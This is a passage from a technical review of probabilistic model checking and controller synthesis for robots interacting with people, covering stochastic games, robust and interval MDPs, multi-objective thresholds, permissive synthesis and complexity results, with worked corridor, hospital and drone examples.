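On a grid, two objects are often equally far away, and the model does not specify which one the person attends to. In one example, one obstacle is about 26 degrees to one side of the person's path and another, at the same distance, is about 63 degrees to the other side. The scores for left, straight on and right are 0.53, 0.66 and 0.30 if the person attends to the obstacle nearer their path, and 0.53, 0.93 and 0.42 if they attend to the other. At a temperature of 0.5, the person would walk straight on with probability 0.44 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. Junges and colleagues left such ties open as uncontrollable choices.

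The first analysis covered the human alone, on a grid of about 20 by 20 cells. At low temperatures, most of the simulated people reached the far side, but most needed more than 30 steps. The probability of arriving varied significantly with how ties were broken, unless behaviour was very erratic.

They then added a robot that alternated moves with the human and could move forward or turn left or right on the spot. The model became a turn-based game because the robot's choices were controllable but the ties were not. The robot had to maximise its probability of crossing the grid without a crash, however the ties were resolved. The table shows the sizes and times.

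| Grid | Obstacles, litter and waypoints | States | Time to build | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 1, 1, 2 | 2.5 million | 36 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 8 by 8 | 1, 1, 3 | 4.9 million | 1.7 hours | 50 minutes |
| 8 by 8 | 2, 1, 3 | 8.4 million | 4.1 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 8 by 8 | 2, 2, 3 | 16 million | 20 hours | 3 hours |
| 11 by 11 | 2, 2, 3 | 74 million | 198 hours | not attempted |

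Each extra object nearly doubles the number of states, because the model has to record whether the object is still there. Building the model took longer than solving it because the learned tables contain so many different probabilities. On the larger grids, the description of the human was tens of thousands of lines long, and the software for games had to generate the states one by one.

Software for MDPs could store the states far more compactly, so the researchers also turned the game into an MDP by letting the robot decide the ties. The 11 by 11 model then took 19 seconds to build and about four hours to solve, though the policy was almost the same after the first 40 minutes. But letting the robot decide which obstacle the human notices assumes the best case, so the resulting probability is no longer guaranteed.

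The analysis also exposed faults in the human model. The simulated people walked in wavy lines because the tables rewarded reaching waypoints but did not penalise walking in circles. They often walked off the grid because the tables did not account for its edges. Some outliers in the tables caused strange behaviour. Junges and colleagues also considered a single softmax and the lack of memory rough approximations of human variability.

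The evidence for how the human responds to the robot was weaker than for how they walk. There was no suitable data on how people avoid a moving obstacle, so in one version the human ignored the robot, and in the other they treated it as a stationary obstacle. The researchers reported computing times for the robot but no success probabilities, so the study shows that synthesis against such a model is possible on a small grid, but not how safe the robot would be.

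### When the probabilities are uncertain too

A designer may know neither the other agent's policy nor the exact effects of the two agents' actions. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, combine the two kinds of uncertainty by putting intervals on the transition probabilities of a concurrent game. The agent's guaranteed value is then

max over π of min over σ of min over P of Pr(φ | π, σ, P),

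where P ranges over the transition probabilities that the intervals allow.

They reduce this to an ordinary concurrent game. After the players choose actions a and b in state s, the game enters an extra state, where nature picks a distribution from the intervals for that pair of actions. Nature and the opponent are both adversarial to the agent, so they can be treated as one player. The algorithm does not need to build the extra states. In each round, it uses the sorting procedure for interval MDPs to find the worst distribution for every pair of actions, then solves the linear program with the resulting values.

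In the corridor, suppose the probabilities 0.2 and 0.4 could each be too high or too low by up to 0.1. In the worst case, they are 0.1 and 0.3. The robot should then take the window side with probability 0.44 instead of 0.43, and its guaranteed probability of success falls from 0.66 to 0.61.

He and Parker prove that nature may choose before or after the players without changing the value. The order mattered in the example with 55 and 75 because one x governed both actions, so nature could not make both as bad as possible at once. With intervals, every pair of actions has its own distribution, and nature can fix the worst one for each pair in advance. (Their lemma that both players have optimal memoryless policies needs a qualification. In the game with the cyclist, whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, the robot has only near-optimal ones.)

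They tested the method on existing games by letting every probability other than 0 and 1 vary by a small amount. In one game, two robots start in opposite corners of a grid and each tries to reach the other's corner, while obstacles sometimes deflect them. The table shows how high a probability of arriving without a collision one robot can guarantee when the number of steps allowed equals the grid's width and the probabilities can vary by 0.01.

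| Grid | Exact probabilities | Uncertain probabilities | Computing time, exact | Computing time, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.05 s | 0.09 s |
| 8 by 8 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.59 s | 0.97 s |
| 12 by 12 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 3.90 s | 7.21 s |

An error of one percentage point in each transition becomes a loss of ten points on the largest grid, because small losses accumulate along a run. On benchmarks where the players had opposite aims, the robust version took at most about twice as long to compute as the non-robust one. On the largest of these, a communication protocol with 2.2 million states, it was slightly faster (71 minutes instead of 78) because it needed fewer rounds.

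The number of actions affected the running time more than the number of states did. A network model with 32,000 states and up to 16 actions for one player and 8 for the other took about 14 minutes, while a version of the protocol with 413,000 states and few choices took about five. The published expected costs are harder to interpret, because when a player tries to minimise a cost, the robust value is slightly lower than the ordinary one, although a hostile nature should raise it.

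In all these games, the players see the whole state. In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) consider teams whose members see only part of it, using models whose transition probabilities may be slightly wrong. If members can remember everything they have observed, no algorithm can always decide whether a team can enforce its specification, even when nothing in the game is random. Berthon and colleagues make the problem decidable by limiting each member to a fixed amount of memory.

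### Equilibria and their limits

People seldom want a robot to fail, so an alternative to max-min is to give each player its own aim and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. He and Parker also study this case, and they require the equilibrium to be robust, meaning that it remains an equilibrium under every set of probabilities that the intervals allow.

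A robust equilibrium may not exist. Suppose a person can take either of two routes, and each gets them to work on time with an unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The person does best by always taking the better route, but no single policy is best both when the left is better and when the right is, so there is no robust equilibrium. A max-min policy still exists, since either route guarantees a probability of at least 0.4. A max-min policy needs only a guaranteed result, whereas a robust equilibrium requires that the person would not want to change policy after learning the true probabilities. An equilibrium can exist if the definition allows a small possible gain from changing. For example, a person who chooses between the routes with a fair coin could never gain more than 0.1 by switching.

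Robust equilibria also take much longer to compute. For the two robots on the 12 by 12 grid, the time rose from 9 seconds with exact probabilities to 48 minutes with uncertain ones. The algorithm has to list the equilibria at each state and check whether either player could gain by deviating under some allowed probabilities. In another version of the game, where each robot minimised its own expected cost, He and Parker found no robust equilibrium.

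### Planning for people who are not hostile

Assuming goodwill has both a benefit and a risk in the corridor example. Suppose the person wants the robot to get past as much as the designer does. Then there are two equilibria in which the robot is certain to succeed, one with the robot by the window and the person by the wall, and one with their positions swapped. The max-min policy guarantees only a 0.66 probability of success, because it is designed for a person who is trying to block the robot.

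However, the robot cannot bring about an equilibrium by itself. If it steps to the window side expecting the person to take the wall side, but the person also steps to the window side, the robot succeeds with probability 0.2. Choosing the equilibrium with the highest total success does not help, since both equilibria give perfect success. The equilibrium condition means only that the person would not gain by deviating. It does not limit the robot's loss if the person deviates anyway, by mistake or because their aims differ from what the designer assumed.

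Leader-follower models, also called Stackelberg games, remove the need to guess which equilibrium the person has in mind. The leader commits to an action or policy, and the follower sees it and responds in their own interest. For example, if a robot moves clearly to one side, the person has an obvious response. These models suit encounters where one party can signal early, as when a car slows down well before a crossing. The table compares the robot's policies under three assumptions about the person.

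| Robot's policy | Person sees the move and gives way | Person chooses at the same moment, worst case | Person sees the move and blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window side | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wall side | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Window side with probability 3/7 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

Being seen helps the robot if the person gives way but harms it if the person is hostile. When the robot is the leader, both fixed sides are equally good if the person cooperates, but the wall side is better if the person does not. A designer can therefore still use the worst case to choose between policies that look equal when the person is assumed to cooperate.

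The main advantage of max-min is that its guarantee holds whatever the person wants, notices or understands. It covers distraction and error as well as malice, provided the model includes the resulting actions and reflects what the person can see. Its weakness is that it also has to cover a pedestrian who steps out precisely because the car can no longer stop. If covering that case leaves no policy above the threshold, the designer may have good reason to assume more about people, but must then support that assumption with evidence.

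Suppose a fraction x of people in the corridor see the robot move to the wall side and give way, and the rest behave as badly as possible. The robot then succeeds with probability x + 0.4(1 − x). To meet a threshold of 0.9, the designer has to show that at least five people in six will see the robot move and give way.

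## How can one policy meet a safety and a goal requirement?

The car's specification so far, "(not collision) until end", is a single formula with a single threshold, so it treats a collision and a failure to arrive as equally bad. A designer who cares more about avoiding collisions than about arriving can instead write two formulas, "always not collision" and "eventually end", and give each its own threshold. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2007) studies how to check an MDP against several formulas at once.

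The two ways of writing the requirement can rank policies differently. Suppose a hospital robot has ten minutes to take medicine to a ward, where it parks. It could bump into someone on the way and still arrive in time. The table gives invented probabilities for two policies.

| Outcome | Cautious policy | Bold policy |
|---|---|---|
| In time, no collision | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Late, no collision | 0.29 | 0.02 |
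| In time, after a collision | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Late, after a collision | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The single formula "no collision until the ward" counts only the first row, so it ranks the bold policy higher, at 0.88 to 0.70. But the bold policy avoids collisions with probability only 0.90, compared with 0.99 for the cautious one. If the designer requires at least 0.95 for safety, only the cautious policy passes. Compared with the cautious policy, the bold one has 27 percentage points fewer late deliveries without a collision, 18 points more clean arrivals and 9 points more collisions. The single formula counts the extra clean arrivals but doesn't penalise the extra collisions, because it scores a collision the same as a late delivery.

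A designer could also enforce 0.95 for safety by setting the single formula's threshold to 0.95, but the robot would then have to be on time in 95 per cent of runs too. Separate thresholds of 0.95 for safety and 0.80 for punctuality guarantee only 0.75 for the single formula, because the 5 per cent of runs with a collision and the 20 per cent that are late may be different runs.

### Tossing a coin between two policies

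With thresholds of 0.95 for safety and 0.80 for the goal, neither policy passes. The cautious one achieves 0.99 and 0.70, and the bold one 0.90 and 0.96. However, the robot can toss a biased coin before it sets off and follow the bold policy with probability q. Its probabilities are then

no collision: 0.99 − 0.09q,
arrival in time: 0.70 + 0.26q.

The safety threshold requires q to be at most 0.444, and the goal threshold requires it to be at least 0.385. With q = 0.4, the robot meets both thresholds, achieving 0.954 for safety and 0.804 for the goal. It must remember the result of the toss for the whole run.

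The calculation also works for worst-case values. If 0.99 and 0.90 are lower bounds over a set of models, then 0.954 is a lower bound for the mixture, because each policy meets its own bound whenever the coin selects it.

One objection to the mixture is that 40 per cent of runs use a policy that fails the safety threshold. Those runs each have a 10 per cent risk of collision and account for 87 per cent of all collisions (0.04 of the total probability of 0.046). In the mixture's defence, it causes no more collisions over many deliveries than a policy with a 4.6 per cent risk on every run, and everyone in the corridor faces the same risk before the toss.

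That defence is good enough if the threshold exists to limit the total number of collisions, but it is weak if the threshold should protect each person on each trip, because the robot has the result of the toss before it sets off. A hospital that would refuse to send out a robot with a 10 per cent risk should also refuse when a coin toss selects that risk. To protect each person, it should require every policy in the mixture to meet the safety threshold, which leaves no solution in this example. A better policy might replace the coin with an observation, for instance by driving boldly only when the corridor is empty.

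### The Pareto curve

A pair of values is achievable if some policy guarantees at least that much of each. An achievable pair is Pareto optimal if no policy can improve one value without worsening the other, and the Pareto curve consists of all such pairs. Since the agent can choose at random between any two policies, with any probabilities, every point on the line between two achievable points is also achievable. If the hospital robot has only its two policies, its curve is the line from (0.99, 0.70) to (0.90, 0.96). At a safety level of 0.95, the goal value on this line is 0.816, just above the required 0.80.

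*Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) gives the example of a rescue robot that must reach a victim by a short route while avoiding fires. One route averages 6.66 road blocks and 1.12 fire zones, while another averages 8.89 blocks and passes no fire zones. The points between them on the Pareto curve require a randomised policy. In *Markov decision processes with multiple objectives* (2006), Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger proved that, for discounted rewards in a known MDP, some memoryless policy achieves each Pareto-optimal point, though it may have to randomise.

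An algorithm can test a pair of thresholds without computing the whole curve. It gives each objective a weight, finds the policy with the highest weighted sum, and compares that sum with the thresholds' sum under the same weights. For the hospital robot, the steps could be as follows.

1. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the bold policy is best, at 0.93. The thresholds come to 0.875, so they may be achievable, but the bold policy alone does not meet them.
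2. With weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for the goal, the thresholds come to 0.92 and the bold policy to only 0.912. The cautious policy is now best, at 0.932.
3. The thresholds lie below the line between the two policies, so the algorithm stops and returns a mixture.

If the thresholds were 0.97 and 0.85, no mixture of policies could meet both. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the weighted sum of the thresholds would be 0.94, but the highest weighted sum any policy can reach is about 0.918.

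Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues extended this method to interval MDPs in *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2017) and proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard. It is hard partly because the agent may have to remember which of n targets it has already reached, which can multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ. Their algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, although each weighted problem takes only polynomial time. The final policy chooses randomly among deterministic ones.

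They tested it on a simulated robot with noisy motion, modelled as an interval MDP with 204 states. The robot had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle and without travelling too far. When it had to succeed with probability 0.95 and could travel 50 units on average, it took a long route through open space. When the required probability was 0.66 and the average distance limit was 25 units, it went through a narrow gap. With 0.90 and 45 units, it chose at random between safe and reckless behaviour, as the hospital robot does.

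### When each requirement has its own worst case

Of the possible models, the one that is worst for safety may not be the worst for the goal. Suppose the visitors in the hospital either hurry, and may step in front of the robot, or stroll, and delay it. The table shows invented figures for one policy.

| | Hurrying visitors | Strolling visitors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
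| Arrival in time | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average of the two | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The thresholds of 0.95 and 0.80 also average 0.875, so by its weighted sum this policy looks just good enough. In fact it fails both thresholds, one with each kind of visitor. The average of its two separate worst cases is only 0.835. In general,

min over M of [w S(M) + (1 − w) G(M)] ≥ w min over M of S(M) + (1 − w) min over M of G(M),

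where S and G are the probabilities of staying safe and reaching the goal. When the weights are positive, the two sides are equal only if some single model is worst for both.

Hahn and colleagues define the two sides as equal. Their algorithm finds the transition probabilities that are worst for the weighted sum and evaluates each objective under those probabilities. In the example, it would give the policy a safety value of 1.00, which is the value for strolling visitors. When the algorithm finds that no policy meets the thresholds, that result is still correct, because the left side is never too low. When it returns a policy, the designer should compute the worst case of each objective separately before relying on that policy.

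The same difficulty affects reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises a reward subject to a safety constraint. A standard method adds to the objective a weighted penalty for violating the constraint. In an ordinary MDP with a strictly feasible policy, the best weight makes the optimal value of the penalised problem equal that of the constrained problem, a property known as strong duality. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that strong duality can fail when the model is uncertain, using a counterexample with only two states, two actions and one uncertain probability.

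*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why the usual proof of strong duality fails. The proof needs a convex set of visit distributions, which record how often each policy visits each state, but the set may not be convex if each policy faces its own worst model. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers recovered strong duality by letting the agent randomise over a collection of policies.

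Ganguly and colleagues' method reduces the worst constraint violation while any violation is serious, and otherwise lowers the objective, so it needs no weights to trade one off against the other. It uses a separate worst-case model for each quantity. An earlier method, in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024), starts with a guess at an achievable objective value, searches for a policy that meets it, and adjusts the guess. On four test problems, the newer method was about two to six times as fast.

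### Two requirements against a free opponent

Adding a second requirement can make the order of max and min matter when the other agent chooses its own policy. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a robot or a person chooses the lift for each delivery, and the designer wants each of two lifts to get at least half the trips. If the robot picks the left lift with probability x and the person picks it with probability y, the left lift's share is (x + y)/2. Both requirements hold only if x = 1 − y, so the robot can be sure of meeting them only if it knows y before choosing x.

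A robot that knew the person's choice y could always choose the right x, but no single x works for every y. The person has no policy that defeats every x either. Games in which neither side has a winning policy are called undetermined. A designer who finds no suitable policy for a single requirement knows that the opponent has one policy that defeats all of the agent's policies, but there may be no such policy when there are several requirements. *Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives* (2021) explains that an agent that has to commit first may then be unable to achieve the values it could achieve by moving second.

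Memory requirements grow too. In *On Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013) give an example where the agent must reach each of three places with probability one third, and the opponent can repeatedly check whether it is keeping to those proportions. Making up a shortfall for one place creates a larger one for another, so the agent needs a new probability each time, and infinitely many in all. They also prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a deterministic policy meets several requirements in such a game. A hospital that rules out randomised policies therefore makes the general problem harder.

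The general question is still open for randomised policies and numerical thresholds. Chen and colleagues showed how to approximate the Pareto curve for games that are certain to end, and *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games* (2016) proved that the question can be decided exactly for such games with two objectives. The hospital robot's problem is of this kind if the ten-minute limit ends every run.

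More is known when each requirement must hold either with probability 1 or with probability above 0. Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026), in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, proved that the game is determined when all of these requirements must hold together, as in "never collide, with probability 1, and reach the ward with probability 1". They also proved that finding the winner of such a game is PSPACE-complete. If the designer freely combines both kinds of requirement using "and" and "or", the game may be undetermined, and nobody knows whether an algorithm can always solve it.

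### A drone and its operator

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) applies these methods to a drone that surveys a road network with six waypoints. Some roads pass through restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary may detect the drone. The drone plans most of its route, while a human operator points the camera and, at three checkpoints, chooses the next road.

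The operator's workload is high or low with equal probability. In the main example, the operator gets a good image with probability 0.9 when the workload is low and 0.8 when it is high. After ten images, fatigue multiplies these probabilities by 0.7. After a bad image, the drone circles the waypoint again, which takes 10 time units, compared with 60 for a section of road. Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators, so they invented numbers based on general trends in human performance research.

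In the first model, the operator chose roads with fixed probabilities, which made the system an MDP with about 60,000 states. For a mission to three waypoints, the fastest plan took about 400 time units and entered restricted zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones completely took at least 1,040 units. Choosing between those two plans by coin toss would average 720 units and 0.375 visits, so the Pareto curve between them must be at least that good. The operator's choice of roads affected the curve more than accuracy did, and fatigue seemed to matter least.

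The best plan also depended on the operator. The drone used eight units of fuel with an operator who always avoided the zones, and five with one who tended to enter them, though in the second case it flew through a zone.

In the second model, the operator could choose any road at a checkpoint, and the drone had to prepare for the worst choice. Such an operator could send the drone round a loop for ever, so the researchers added a probability that the operator would leave the choice to the drone. When the operator never left the choice to the drone, the expected mission time was about 3,500 units, far longer than with fixed probabilities. When the operator left at least 40 per cent of the choices to the drone, the expected time was at most about 500 units.

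The longer times, unlike the figure of 400, are upper bounds for any choice of roads, but they still depend on the assumed camera accuracy and delegation rate. Feng and colleagues also proposed a compromise, in which the operator may follow any mixture of several distributions learned from data. The designer can find which distribution limits performance most and collect more data about it.

### Returning a set of allowed actions

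If a fire blocks the planned road, a robot with a single policy may need other actions that still meet the specification. Permissive synthesis provides these by returning a multi-strategy, which gives a set of allowed actions for each state. Every policy that chooses only from these sets meets the specification. The allowed actions have to be checked together, because waiting once may be harmless but a robot that always waits never reaches its destination.

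Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, do this for interval MDPs. In their small example, a robot can move fast and reach its goal in one step with probability 0.78, or move at medium speed, which is safer but takes two steps. Each probability may be wrong by up to 0.1. The robot must succeed with probability at least 0.65. The fast action guarantees a success probability of 0.68, so it is allowed. The medium action guarantees less than 0.65, partly because the error can occur at both steps. If the designer lowers the threshold to 0.6 or reduces the possible error to 0.05, both actions are allowed.

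To find the largest number of allowed actions, the method uses a variable y(s, a), which is 1 if action a is allowed in state s and 0 if not. Another variable, x(s), is a lower bound on the probability of success from s. The problem, slightly simplified, is

maximise Σ y(s, a) subject to
x(start) ≥ p,
x(s) ≤ Σ P(s′) x(s′) + K(1 − y(s, a)),

with at least one allowed action in each state and x = 1 at the goal. The last inequality must hold for every action and every extreme distribution P that the intervals allow. K is a number so large that the inequality has no effect when y(s, a) is 0. Every allowed action therefore has to be good enough, whereas ordinary synthesis needs only one that is.

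Huynh and colleagues also used linear programming duality to derive a compact version that avoids listing every extreme distribution. On an aircraft problem with 640 states, it reduced the number of inequalities from 2.8 million to 60,000. The table shows the largest version of each of their four test problems. The percentages are the shares of actions that remain available in states that offer a choice.

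| Problem | States | Kept by one policy | Kept by the multi-strategy | Time, full list | Time, compact version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 640 | 26% | 99% | 145 s | 4 s |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 567 | 33% | 97% | 2,565 s | 4,030 s |
| Obstacle course | 113,036 | 24% | 74% | 3 s | 15 s |
| Warehouse | 11,012 | 50% | 99.98% | 0.7 s | 3 s |

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. The obstacle course has the most states, but its published counts imply that only 28 of them offer a choice of action. The vehicle problem has 488 such states and took more than 40 minutes. The percentages also count all actions equally, so an action in a state the robot rarely visits adds as much as one at the start of its route.

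Permissive synthesis can also handle two objectives. For the rescue robot, *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* describes a multi-strategy that allows both the 6.66-block route and the 8.89-block route, for people who are unsure how much weight to give distance and risk. In its online study with 100 participants, 71 per cent of answers rated such plans as more informative than a single route, but participants showed no significant overall preference for them.

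However, this kind of multi-strategy cannot replace the coin toss, because every deterministic policy that keeps to the allowed actions must meet both thresholds by itself. If the hospital robot has only its cautious and bold policies, and neither meets both thresholds, permissive synthesis finds no solution, even though a mixture of the two would meet them.

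## Why is synthesis under nondeterminism hard?

The designer first has to tell the software which open choices belong to the agent. An MDP has only one kind of choice, so a program that maximises over it treats every choice as the agent's. If the model also leaves the other agent's moves open, the program picks those too and returns a plan that works only if the other agent cooperates.

Suppose a robot reaches a doorway as a person approaches from the other side. In this first state, the robot can take another corridor, which succeeds with probability 0.8, or enter the doorway. Entering leads to a second state, where the person chooses what to do. The robot then succeeds with probability 0.98 if the person gives way and 0.3 if they walk on.

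| Who makes the person's choice | Calculation | Value | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | max(0.8, max(0.98, 0.3)) | 0.98 | Enter |
| The person | max(0.8, min(0.98, 0.3)) | 0.80 | Go round |

With a threshold of 0.9, the first calculation reports success although no policy solves the problem. The plan it produces succeeds with probability 0.3 if the person walks on, whereas a different policy would guarantee 0.8. Computing the minimum instead does not help, because the program then minimises over the robot's choices too and returns 0.3.

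Suilen and colleagues call a value optimistic if nature cooperates with the agent. The optimistic value is never below the max-min value, so if it misses the threshold, the designer can stop looking for a policy. It can also be easier to compute, because for convex rectangular sets linear programs can find it, while the natural counterpart for the worst case is not convex. The mistaken model may therefore run faster than the correct one. A designer can catch the mistake by reading the returned policy, which should never prescribe an action for the person.

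### Checking, synthesis and parameter synthesis

If the person gives way with probability y, entering the doorway succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.68y. With a threshold of 0.75, a designer could ask three questions.

| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Do all policies meet the threshold for all y? | No, entering may achieve only 0.3 |
| Synthesis | Is there a policy that meets it for all y? | Yes, going round |
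| Parameter synthesis | Is there a y for which all policies meet it? | Yes, for example y = 0.7 |

Parameter synthesis suits a designer who can influence y, perhaps with a sign asking people to give way. As Suilen and colleagues point out, it reverses the quantifiers of robust synthesis. The robot cannot work out what to do when y is unknown just from knowing that y = 0.7 would be enough. The two problems can also have different yes-or-no answers. If the robot could also stand still for ever, no y would make all its policies succeed, but it could still succeed by going round.

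A failed check also leaves open whether a better policy exists. It produces only one bad combination, here a robot that enters and a person who walks on. Checking is a single search for such a combination, whereas synthesis has to search for the worst behaviour for each candidate policy. Rectangular sets avoid this nested search because the calculation can work backwards one state at a time.

### Dependencies between states

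Without rectangularity, finding the worst case can be intractable even for one given policy. Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that relies on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some route through a network visits every place exactly once and returns to the start. The proof turns the network into a robust MDP.

1. Each place becomes a state. The agent has no choices, and nature sets the probabilities of moving along the links.
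2. The probabilities of entering each place must add up to 1, just as the probabilities of leaving it do. This constraint makes the states depend on one another.
3. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever the run is at the start. Rewards are discounted, so nature wants to delay each return.

With n places, the constraint limits the average time between returns to n steps. Nature reaches the lowest conceivable total only if every return takes exactly n steps, which requires a Hamiltonian cycle. For four places and a discount factor of 0.9, that total is 1/(1 − 0.9⁴), or about 2.91. If the worst case is higher, the network has no Hamiltonian cycle. A fast method for computing the worst case would therefore also be a fast way to determine whether a network has one.

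Grand-Clément shows that evaluation is NP-hard even if the next state follows the same unknown distribution whatever the current state. He credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with finding the proof.

That proof needs rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, working backwards is possible for this set and some other non-rectangular ones. But Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that the answer is then the same as for some rectangular set, so linking states, which designers do to avoid unnecessary caution, has no benefit in these cases.

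Settling for a nearly optimal policy does not always make the problem easier either. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding a policy within a certain fixed error of the best is NP-hard when the transition probabilities are rectangular but the cost function can be any of a finite list, which links the costs in different states. It also proves that deciding whether any policy satisfies the constraints of a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard, even with rectangular transition probabilities, so adding a second requirement can make a tractable problem intractable.

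Changing the objective can make synthesis harder. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies regret, how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the true model. If linear inequalities can link the states in any way, minimising the worst-case regret is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers.

### How hard are rectangular sets?

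Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies discounted rewards with model sets described by linear inequalities. If the set is rectangular over states and actions, deciding whether some policy meets a threshold is in NP. This means a computer can quickly verify a "yes" answer when given a suitable memoryless deterministic policy, which it can evaluate with a linear program.

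Policy iteration alternately evaluates and improves a policy. For a fixed discount factor, it finds the best policy in polynomial time, but the bound on the number of rounds grows as the discount factor approaches 1. With 100 states, the bound is about 12 times as high for a discount factor of 0.99 as for 0.9. The car's problem has no discounting, so this bound does not apply to it.

If nature's choices for different actions in the same state may be linked, Pérez shows only that the problem is in PSPACE. The probabilities in a randomised policy can also be irrational. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and whole-number rewards in which the best memoryless policy picks one action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73.

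Pérez also proves that the discounted problem is at least as hard as solving parity games, and says that whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question. Parity games convert into mean-payoff games without chance states, so Lu, Xiao and Fang's polynomial algorithm for a fixed number of chance states seems to settle that question. If so, the comparison with parity games is no longer evidence that the robust problem is hard.

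*Polytopal Stochastic Games* (Castro and D'Argenio, 2025) shows that the threshold problem for reaching a target without discounting is in both NP and coNP, so "yes" and "no" answers both have evidence that can be checked quickly. The result covers turn-based games with a second player as well as uncertain probabilities. *Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2023) proves that the threshold problem is also in both classes for average reward over an unlimited time.

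All these results concern the hardest inputs of a given size. Typical inputs may be much easier, as the speed of the program by Meggendorfer and colleagues suggests.

### States the agent cannot see

A parked van may hide a pedestrian from the car. The car's past observations are then evidence about where the pedestrian is, so its policy needs an action for every possible sequence of observations. With two possible observations per step, there are 1,024 sequences after ten steps and more than 10¹⁵ after fifty.

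A deadline keeps the number of sequences finite. Without one, computing the best policy for a POMDP is undecidable in general, as Suilen and colleagues note. The same is true of robust POMDPs, since they include ordinary ones as a special case. For example, if an agent observes nothing, its deterministic policies are fixed sequences of actions, and the designer wants to know whether any sequence achieves more than the threshold. A program can try longer and longer sequences, and will eventually find a suitable one if it exists. If none exists, the program may search forever, because there is no general rule for when to stop. The threshold problem can still be solved to within a small error when the hidden state is a person's fixed type.

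The table summarises the results so far. "In" gives an upper limit on the difficulty and "hard" a lower one.

| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One known MDP | Polynomial time |
| Rectangular over states and actions, discounted reward | In NP, and polynomial time for a fixed discount factor |
| Rectangular over states only, discounted reward | In PSPACE |
| Rectangular over states and actions, reaching a target | In NP and coNP |
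| Linked states, evaluating one policy | NP-hard |
| Hidden states, no deadline | Undecidable |

### Transitions that may have probability zero

Lowering a bound from a tiny positive number to 0 can cut the worst-case probability of reaching a target from 1 to 0, as it did for the robot in a loop. This jump causes trouble for algorithms that analyse the model's graph before computing any values. The graph records only which transitions are possible, and the algorithms use it to find states that cannot reach the target and states that are certain to. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) calls a transition vanishing if some parameter values reduce its probability to zero. If no transition can vanish, one analysis of the graph is valid for every model in the set, but if 20 transitions can vanish independently, there are 2²⁰ (more than a million) possible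 graphs. Suilen and colleagues report that researchers often assume the graph never changes.

*The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains why avoiding zeros by giving every impossible transition a tiny probability defeats the purpose. Every state becomes reachable from every other, so every policy reaches the target with probability 1. A robot whose policy is to stay in its charger would eventually arrive at the ward. By the same reasoning, every policy would eventually cause a collision.

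### More people, more states

In the nine-cell crossing, the car can be in five cells and the pedestrian in seven, which gives at most 35 combinations of positions. With five such pedestrians there are up to 5 × 7⁵ = 84,035, and with ten, up to about 1.4 billion. Unknown types multiply in the same way, so if each of ten pedestrians may be one of two types, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible environments.

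An algorithm that takes polynomial time in the size of the model can still take exponential time in the number of people, because the model can grow exponentially as people are added. Extra objects had a similar effect in the walking model of Junges and colleagues.

### Simplifying the problem

Abstraction merges similar states, which can weaken the guarantee. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road with probability 0.1 from cell c1 and 0.3 from cell c3, and the car succeeds only if the pedestrian passes through both cells without stepping into the road. The probability of success is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the designer merges the two cells and gives the merged state an interval from 0.1 to 0.3, the worst case is 0.3 in both cells, and the guaranteed probability of success falls to 0.7² = 0.49. The guarantee is still valid, but the designer may have to reject a policy that is good enough.

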